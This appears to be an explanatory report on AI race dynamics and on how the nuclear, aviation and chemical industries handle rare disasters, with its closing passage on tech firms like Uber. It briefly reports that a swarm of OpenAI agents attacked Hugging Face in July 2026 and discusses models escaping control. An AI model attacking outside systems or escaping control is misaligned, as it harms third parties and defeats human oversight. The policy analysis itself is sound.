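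*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. This can happen when, for example, whichever of two companies builds first has a 5 per cent chance of destroying both, and each is certain that the other will build if it waits. Each company faces the same 5 per cent risk whether it builds or waits, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice, but the profit from being first still gives it a reason to build.

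The argument that someone else will build it anyway depends on each company being certain of what the other will do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries should not take a rival's behaviour as given, because racing makes rivals more likely to race. A government that speeds up because it expects competition may prompt a hesitant country to start competing.

### Would China carry on?

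American companies and officials often name China as the "someone else". Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments don't set the rules for it. But it also says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient for frontier models. A country with a large lead can give up some of it for safety without falling behind, as the leading team does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

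ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. They learn from American models, published research and methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would have about six months' less progress to copy, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power or automated research to shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate it.

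These estimates concern a policy that nobody has tried, and they assume that Chinese companies would remain short of advanced chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power, and estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If these figures are roughly right, competition with China is a reason for the United States not to stop AI development alone for years, but a poor reason to skip a few months of safety work.

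### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The "someone else will" argument also appears in AI companies' written safety policies. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

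OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unguarded model raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is a sensible argument about misuse, since a criminal whom OpenAI turns away could use the other model, but it is much weaker for loss of control. Suppose a rival's model has a 3 per cent chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI's has a 1 per cent chance with full safeguards or 2 per cent with weaker ones. With these invented figures, weakening the safeguards would raise the total risk of catastrophe from about 4 to 4.9 per cent, so full safeguards are about as useful as they would be if the rival's model did not exist.

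If OpenAI applied its condition about overall risk strictly, it would keep the full safeguards in that case. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met, probably while losing customers to the rival. Its promise to remain safer than the other developer also offers little protection if that developer is very careless.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

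Someone else may well build it, and a company that stops alone may lose the money and staff it needs for safety research. But suppose two companies are level, and each would pause only if it were ahead. Neither will pause, even if both think their models are unsafe and would stop if the other did too. Companies that follow this rule can be cautious when they have a lead but not in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that safety will suffer most.

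thezvi has criticised Amodei's reasoning on similar grounds. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that an earlier essay by Amodei committed Anthropic to racing because others would go ahead regardless. Amodei has since written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic would recognise this in time.

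### The calls to slow down together

Companies need an agreement if each would slow down only when the others do. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government to help make one possible. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatures at the start (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later listed 1,386. The employees feared that AI companies would soon automate AI research and that progress would outrun people's ability to control the results. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted governments to develop the technical and legal means to slow the whole field if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

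In September, Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow down. He said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that July. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two.

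Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals, and a joint promise to delay products can look like cartel behavior.

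Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call to slow down but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), however, reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need to slow down together, since Meta had delayed a model on its own.

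Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but did not want the industry to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement to slow down could protect the public from AI, but it could also protect the leading companies from competitors, which is a reason for someone else to set its terms. Amodei's plan relies on governments for much of this, and his second essay proposed laws that would require safety audits and limit the speed of AI development.

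### What companies and governments have agreed

Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also reports that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Each government could treat the other's refusal as confirmation that the race would continue. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found little urgency in Congress either.

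On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused mainly on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. A few days later, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new group of senior officials on AI, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

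Officials and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. If the companies meet these commitments, they will know more about their own models. But none of the commitments limits how fast a company may build more capable models, so a company that holds back still has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

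OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a post on 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and that its own pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost".

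Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and decided to publish its own scores. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of openness makes a race more dangerous because each team learns how close its rivals are. But companies can't enforce a shared limit without knowing who has reached it, and Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post left out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

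Governments have agreed on less than the companies have proposed. The United States and China have established a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them respond to an accident but doesn't commit either to slowing down. Democrats may try to pass AI legislation after they take control of Congress in 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes the G20 group of major economies will agree to an AI compact when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. He has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act, according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

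## How do nuclear power, aviation and chemical companies handle rare disasters?

An AI company that delays a dangerous model can't make its rivals delay theirs. The owners of American nuclear reactors had a similar problem in the 1970s. Each could spend heavily on training and maintenance and still lose public support because of an accident at another company's reactor. After a partial meltdown in 1979, they set up a private body to inspect all their reactors. Airlines and chemical companies also have reasons to care about one another's accidents, but they have responded in different ways and with different results.

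### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should then have closed, but stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, although the light depended only on the electrical signal to the valve.

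Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought from another instrument that the reactor system was too full, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the water. About half the core melted as a result. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby. The clean-up cost about $1 billion.

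Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there made the same mistake with the emergency water, but their reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos urging the company to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

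### How reactor owners inspect one another

Later in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, whose safety record the industry wanted to copy, according to *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He found that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and gave INPO much of the credit for improving them. The book's title refers to the utilities, because an accident at one could ruin the others.

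The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. About every two years, a team visits each plant and compares it with standards that go beyond the legal minimum. The team includes people who do the same jobs at other plants, so they may recognise the shortcuts that staff are tempted to take. INPO gives the plant a numerical score and a list of things to improve, then checks that the managers have made the changes.

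If they haven't, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. INPO can also suspend the company's membership. It can't close a reactor, but it sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures the plants themselves, and the results affect members' premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that owners must carry at least $1.06 billion of this insurance at each site, and that no other company provides it. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured.

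This partly solves Shavell's problem that insurers can't see how careful a firm is, because experienced operators check this for the insurer. INPO keeps the operators' reports confidential because it thinks staff would be less frank if outsiders could read them, but people who live near a plant therefore can't find out its score.

Owners also help one another between inspections. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how an Exelon manager, with the support of all his superiors, spent a week advising operators at River Bend, a plant owned by its competitor Entergy. An accident at River Bend would have harmed Exelon far more than the manager's absence for a week.

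Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's top managers were to blame. The board took INPO's criticism much more seriously now that its reactors were earning no revenue, and the chairman and president left in 1988.

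INPO and the NRC also missed a serious fault at Davis-Besse during their visits and inspections. In 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and the NRC had recently let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks.

The industry's general record is nonetheless good. The median US plant now produces more than 93 per cent of the electricity it could, and Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of 95 reactors received the NRC's top rating. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every owner joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety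 culture the industry had to the protesters who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants.

### Who would pay for a reactor accident?

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has limited what American reactor owners must pay the public after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out how payment would work. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors divide the rest equally, up to $158 million per reactor. A surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. The table applies these rules to three invented accidents:

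| Damage to the public | Paid by the site's insurer | Paid for each of the 95 reactors | Damage above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | None |
| $4 billion | $500 million | $36.8 million | None |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | $83.7 billion |

Each owner has to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the public would wait two years for all the money in the second case and more than six years in the third. Congress would decide what to do about the last $83.7 billion. So far no accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, including legal costs. Their adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families returned what they didn't use, as the adjusters had asked.

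Victims don't have to prove that the operator was at fault, which should get them paid sooner. Owners pay the same share of the second layer for every reactor, including the one that had the accident. Compared with ordinary liability, the Act therefore gives owners more reason to worry about other owners' plants and less reason to worry about the damage their own could cause. An owner whose reactor has an accident would still lose the reactor, which may be worth billions.

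Devanney thinks this shared bill led to INPO's creation, because Three Mile Island made owners realise they insured one another. A rough calculation suggests it can't have been the only reason. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of an accident that uses up the shared fund. The other 94 reactors would then cost each owner about $1.5 million a year on average, or about $141 million for the whole industry. If INPO halved the risk, it would save owners about $70 million a year in these payments, which is less than its annual budget of about $110 million.

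Owners had more to fear from losing the right to run their plants than from sharing the damages of an accident at another plant. A hypothetical reactor that earns $1 million a day would lose $365 million if the government closed it for a year, over twice its largest possible share of those damages. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, all of Japan's reactors were offline for almost two years from September 2013, including those the tsunami had not hit.

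Critics call the Price-Anderson Act a subsidy because it protects reactor owners from the full cost of the worst accidents. Fukushima's damages have exceeded $90 billion. The Act would limit liability for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, to $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims of an uninsured company might get much less money, and later.

New reactors may weaken the mutual interest. Those that generate less than 100 megawatts pay nothing into the shared fund. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO, and that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some may join later, since many are years from generating electricity and INPO designed its methods for large plants. The NRC's chairman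 has defended a plan for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, but that argument will not apply to the newcomers if they stay outside INPO.

### How aviation finds faults before and after a crash

Before an airline can carry passengers on a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must convince a regulator that the design is safe. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under its rules for large airliners, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any combination of failures that could cause one must be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, the FAA takes this term to mean a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

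No manufacturer could show by flying an aircraft that it will have at most one catastrophe per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, it would need 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, which would take 1,000 aircraft a thousand years if each flew 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead test the parts and calculate how failures could combine. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if ice disables both together once in 10 million hours, the real risk is about a thousand times higher. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the engineers have considered shared causes of failure such as ice.

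When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. Barkett and colleagues recommend it as a model for AI because it is independent of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. The NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, so it has no rules of its own to defend when it looks for the cause. A technology company's blameless review can report an engineer's mistake just as honestly, but the company decides who conducts the review and whether anyone else may read it.

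Aviation also collects reports of accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

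In 1976 the FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes in confidence. NASA runs it, so the people who receive the reports have no power to punish anyone. They remove the names and send out warnings about hazards. Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, so a pilot who descends too early has a selfish reason to report it. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year.

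Commercial flying has become far safer. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other hazardous industries for its 2011 report, noted that major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five in 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold. This implies that the risk per flight fell by a factor of roughly 30 to 60. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million, with 244 deaths on board. One year's death toll is a poor measure of the trend because a single crash can change it so much. An Air India crash in June 2025 killed 260 people.

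Better engines and navigation explain some of this improvement, and nobody can fully separate their effect from that of reporting and investigation. Collecting reports also isn't enough if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB later reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to this information before the collision but left the helicopter route open.

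### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators need people who understand new aircraft, and many of those people work for the manufacturers. The FAA therefore lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve technical work on its behalf. In 2011, the Deepwater Horizon Commission praised this arrangement as a good way for industry and government to share experts, and gave Boeing as an example.

That same year, Boeing learned that American Airlines was about to order many fuel-efficient Airbus A320neos. Designing a new aircraft would have taken too long, so Boeing fitted its existing 737 with bigger engines and called it the 737 MAX. Boeing promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training, and agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did.

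The new engines sat further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was pointing steeply upwards. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. In the first design, MCAS needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later expanded its role at low speed, and the new version could move the tail by 2.5 degrees, do so repeatedly, and act on a reading from a single sensor outside the cockpit.

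Boeing's safety analysis assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Democratic staff of the House transportation committee, in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but the staff found no evidence that they had told the agency. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the official who agreed did not know how powerful the system had become.

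On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. The crew's written report left out some of the most important symptoms. The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, and it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

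The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the motor, and Boeing began changing the software. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019, MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and many other countries followed before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA let the MAX carry passengers again in November 2020.

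Barkett and colleagues attribute the failure partly to trust. Boeing and the FAA had worked together successfully for so long that the FAA relied on Boeing's word instead of checking for itself. The FAA had also once appointed Boeing's representatives individually, but from 2009 Boeing chose and managed them. In a 2016 survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and the FAA office overseeing them had only a few dozen staff.

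But the FAA could hardly have done all the work itself. It would have needed to hire hundreds of specialists whom Boeing could pay more, and they might have known less about the 737 than the people designing it. Flying had also become safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers. The worst failures were in sharing information. Boeing made MCAS more dangerous without ensuring that the FAA reassessed it, and employees with the most worrying test result did not pass it on. In 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and gave the FAA a say in which company employees act on its behalf.

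Other countries' regulators largely accepted the FAA's judgment when they approved the MAX, so they made the same mistake. They provided a second check only after the second crash, when they looked at the evidence themselves and reached a different conclusion from the FAA.

An accident involving one aircraft manufacturer does less harm to its competitors than a reactor accident does to other reactor owners. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, while Airbus bore none of that cost and overtook Boeing as the largest maker of airliners in 2019. Airlines could not easily abandon Boeing, because Airbus had a waiting list of several years. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA responded by limiting how many MAXs Boeing could build each month, which hurt the company without leaving airlines dependent on a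 single manufacturer.

### What happened when the chemical industry regulated itself

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction released a cloud of toxic gas that killed thousands of people in the surrounding city. Union Carbide, the American company that owned just over half of the subsidiary running the plant, settled the claims in 1989 for $470 million. The Indian government counted more than half a million injuries, so the settlement came to less than $1,000 per victim.

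The disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In 1985 the Canadian industry launched Responsible Care, a programme in which companies promise to improve their health, safety and environmental performance. The American industry's trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. The association could expel a company that broke the rules, but the Deepwater Horizon Commission cites research that found peer pressure mattered more. At industry meetings, executives from leading companies put pressure on companies that were lagging behind.

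In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this was enough. They compared the toxic emissions that US plants had to report from 1987 onwards with the emissions they would expect from a plant of the same size and industry, because a large pesticide factory will pollute more than a small paint factory even if its managers are more careful. Companies in Responsible Care started out dirtier than average and improved more slowly than non-members.

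King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. In the period they studied, the association had not expelled any member for breaking the programme's rules, and it had no outside inspectors. A company could therefore join, share in the better reputation and change very little. The companies with the worst reputations had the most to gain from this.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), however, they estimated that it increased toxic air pollution by about 16 per cent. Both figures depend on statistical estimates of what members would have done outside the programme. If they are right, one possible explanation is that members used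 the programme's advice where it also saved them money. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms people outside the company.

A trade association may also be a poor inspector because its members pay it to defend them. The Deepwater Horizon Commission found that the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for offshore drilling, had spent years opposing a rule that would have required companies to adopt full safety management systems. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power because it fears that lobbying would damage its credibility. In the mid-2000s, after the period King and Lenox studied, the American chemical association began requiring members to have outside auditors check their management systems.

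### What high-reliability organisations do differently

Outside pressure can give a company a reason to be safe, but its staff may still not know what to do from day to day. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, an electricity company with a nuclear plant, and US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations because all three ran hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

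An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands jets on a crowded, moving deck, beside fuel and bombs. Many of the sailors are about twenty years old, and a large part of the crew leaves every year. Researchers noticed that several people watched each landing and listened to the same radio channels, so that one could catch another's mistake. This redundancy looks wasteful on an ordinary day, since most of the people watching have nothing to correct.

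They also saw that the ship's officers gave orders according to rank in quiet periods, but when many aircraft were landing at once, whoever knew most about the immediate problem made the decisions, regardless of rank. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could stop a landing if he saw something wrong.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe developed these observations into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They describe a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander sent airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool. The next day, the ship held a ceremony to commend the sailor, which showed everyone watching that they could admit an expensive mistake.

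The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy had lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. SUBSAFE formally separates the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule from the engineers who decide which designs are acceptable, and a third group audits the work. A manager who is behind schedule or over budget can choose only from designs the engineers have already approved.

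According to the Deepwater Horizon Commission, the Navy had not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine by 2011. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 16. The only American submarine that sank in that period, the Scorpion in 1968, had not been certified. The Navy's submarines also improved over those decades, but this record is stronger evidence than most studies of high-reliability organisations provide. La Porte and his colleagues chose organisations that already had good records, so they couldn't tell whether others with the same habits had suffered disasters.

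### Do complex systems fail anyway?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however well people run them. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody expects or can easily see. It is tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to another, leaving little time to step in. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex, but its staff have time to correct a mistake in the timetable.

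Perrow argued that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, the people closest to a problem need the freedom to investigate and improvise. In a tightly coupled one, they need to follow a central plan at once, because an improvised fix in one place can cause trouble in another. He argued that an organisation can't fully do both. The Berkeley researchers replied that aircraft carrier crews switch between the two as conditions change, though they practise constantly and have worked with much the same kind of deck for decades.

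Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two views on the US military. He thought this case should favour the optimists most, because the military had enormous resources and strong reasons to prevent an accident with nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used declassified records to show that it had come close to disaster more often than its reputation suggested.

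Sagan found that safeguards could create danger. In the 1960s, the US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland. If the base went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or its radio had failed. In January 1968, a fire broke out on the bomber, and it crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None caused a nuclear explosion. If one had, it might have destroyed both the base and the bomber meant to check on it, and commanders could have mistaken the accident for an attack.

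He also found that organisations often failed to learn from such events, because people who reported them risked blame and superiors wanted to protect the organisation's reputation. This is a serious objection to relying on near misses. The Aviation Safety Reporting System partly avoids this problem by sending reports to NASA instead of a pilot's employer.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because it predicts accidents but not how often they will happen, so a disaster appears to confirm it and a safe decade can always be put down to luck. Its strongest form, that good management can't help much, fits poorly with aviation's safety record, since Perrow himself regarded aircraft as complex and tightly coupled. The FAA's ordinary rule against dangerous single failures would have caught the problem behind the MAX crashes if Boeing had judged the danger correctly, so the crashes support Perrow less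 than they seem to, even though a safety feature caused them. Sagan's narrower claim that a backup can add risk has held up better, and designers should work out how a backup could do so before they rely on it.

### Hospitals that copied the safest industries

Hospitals are the best test of whether ordinary organisations can adopt these practices, since many have tried. Cincinnati Children's Hospital trained its staff to prevent errors, reviewed the causes of serious ones and had its leaders follow up. *Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Serious Safety Events and Improve Patient Safety Culture* (Muething and colleagues, 2012) reported that serious safety events fell by two-thirds, from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days, adjusted for outpatient care. The study had no comparison hospital, and the hospital's own staff decided which events were serious.

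There is more evidence on surgical checklists, which hospitals borrowed from pilots, and it is more discouraging. Before an operation, the team confirms details such as the patient's identity, the procedure and any allergies. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients when eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered 101 of these hospitals and found that complications barely changed and that deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could easily have been chance.

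Ontario's hospitals already had lower death rates, so they had less room to improve. They also reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon talks about something else. A government can check that a form is complete much more easily than it can check that the surgeon listened. The eight original hospitals had volunteered, and their teams received training and attention from researchers.

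Surgeons also bear less of the risk than pilots do. A pilot who ignores a warning will be on board if the plane crashes, and an airline that has several crashes will lose its customers. Hospitals usually harm patients one at a time, and many of those patients were already ill, so the public and the hospital may both miss the pattern.

### How the industries compare with consumer software

The table describes typical arrangements, mainly in the United States. The software column covers products such as photo apps and games, but not software in aircraft and medical devices.

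| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Chemicals | Consumer software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss from an accident? | The plant's owner and neighbours, and the owners of other reactors. Congress decides who pays above about $16.3 billion. | Passengers and crew, then the airline, the manufacturer and their insurers. | Workers and neighbours. The company pays damages only as far as its assets and insurance allow. | Mostly users, who often have little right to compensation, and the company. |
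| Who can stop operation? | The operators and the NRC. INPO can put pressure on the owner. | Pilots, airlines, and the regulator of any country where the aircraft flies. | Plant staff, and regulators, who often need a court's help. | The company, which can usually roll back an update within hours. Regulators rarely do. |
| What evidence is needed before use? | A licence based on a detailed review of the design, possible accidents and staff training. | A certificate based on tests and on calculations of how failures could combine. | Permits and, for the most dangerous processes, an analysis of the hazards. | Whatever tests the company chooses. |
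| What happens to other firms after an accident? | They may share the bill, face new rules and have to close their own reactors. | Airlines with the same model may have to ground it, but a rival manufacturer may gain orders. | They may face new laws and local opposition, but seldom have to close. | They often gain the failed company's customers. |

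## What has happened when technology companies entered dangerous fields?

Several technology companies have moved into work where mistakes kill people, but their failures are better documented than their successes. Investigators write hundreds of pages about a fatal accident and nothing about a start-up that hired good safety engineers and hurt nobody. Uber, Cruise and the submersible company OceanGate are well documented because something went badly wrong. Including Waymo and SpaceX offsets some of that bias, since both tried something new and dangerous and now lead their fields. We can learn from five companies picked for their records that the old habits sometimes survive, and what can change them, but not how often either happens or whether an established carmaker or shipyard would have had fewer accidents doing the same work.

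Driverless cars allow the fairest comparison, because several companies put similar machines on American streets within a few years of one another.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber employee in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

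The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators told investigators they routinely met such people.

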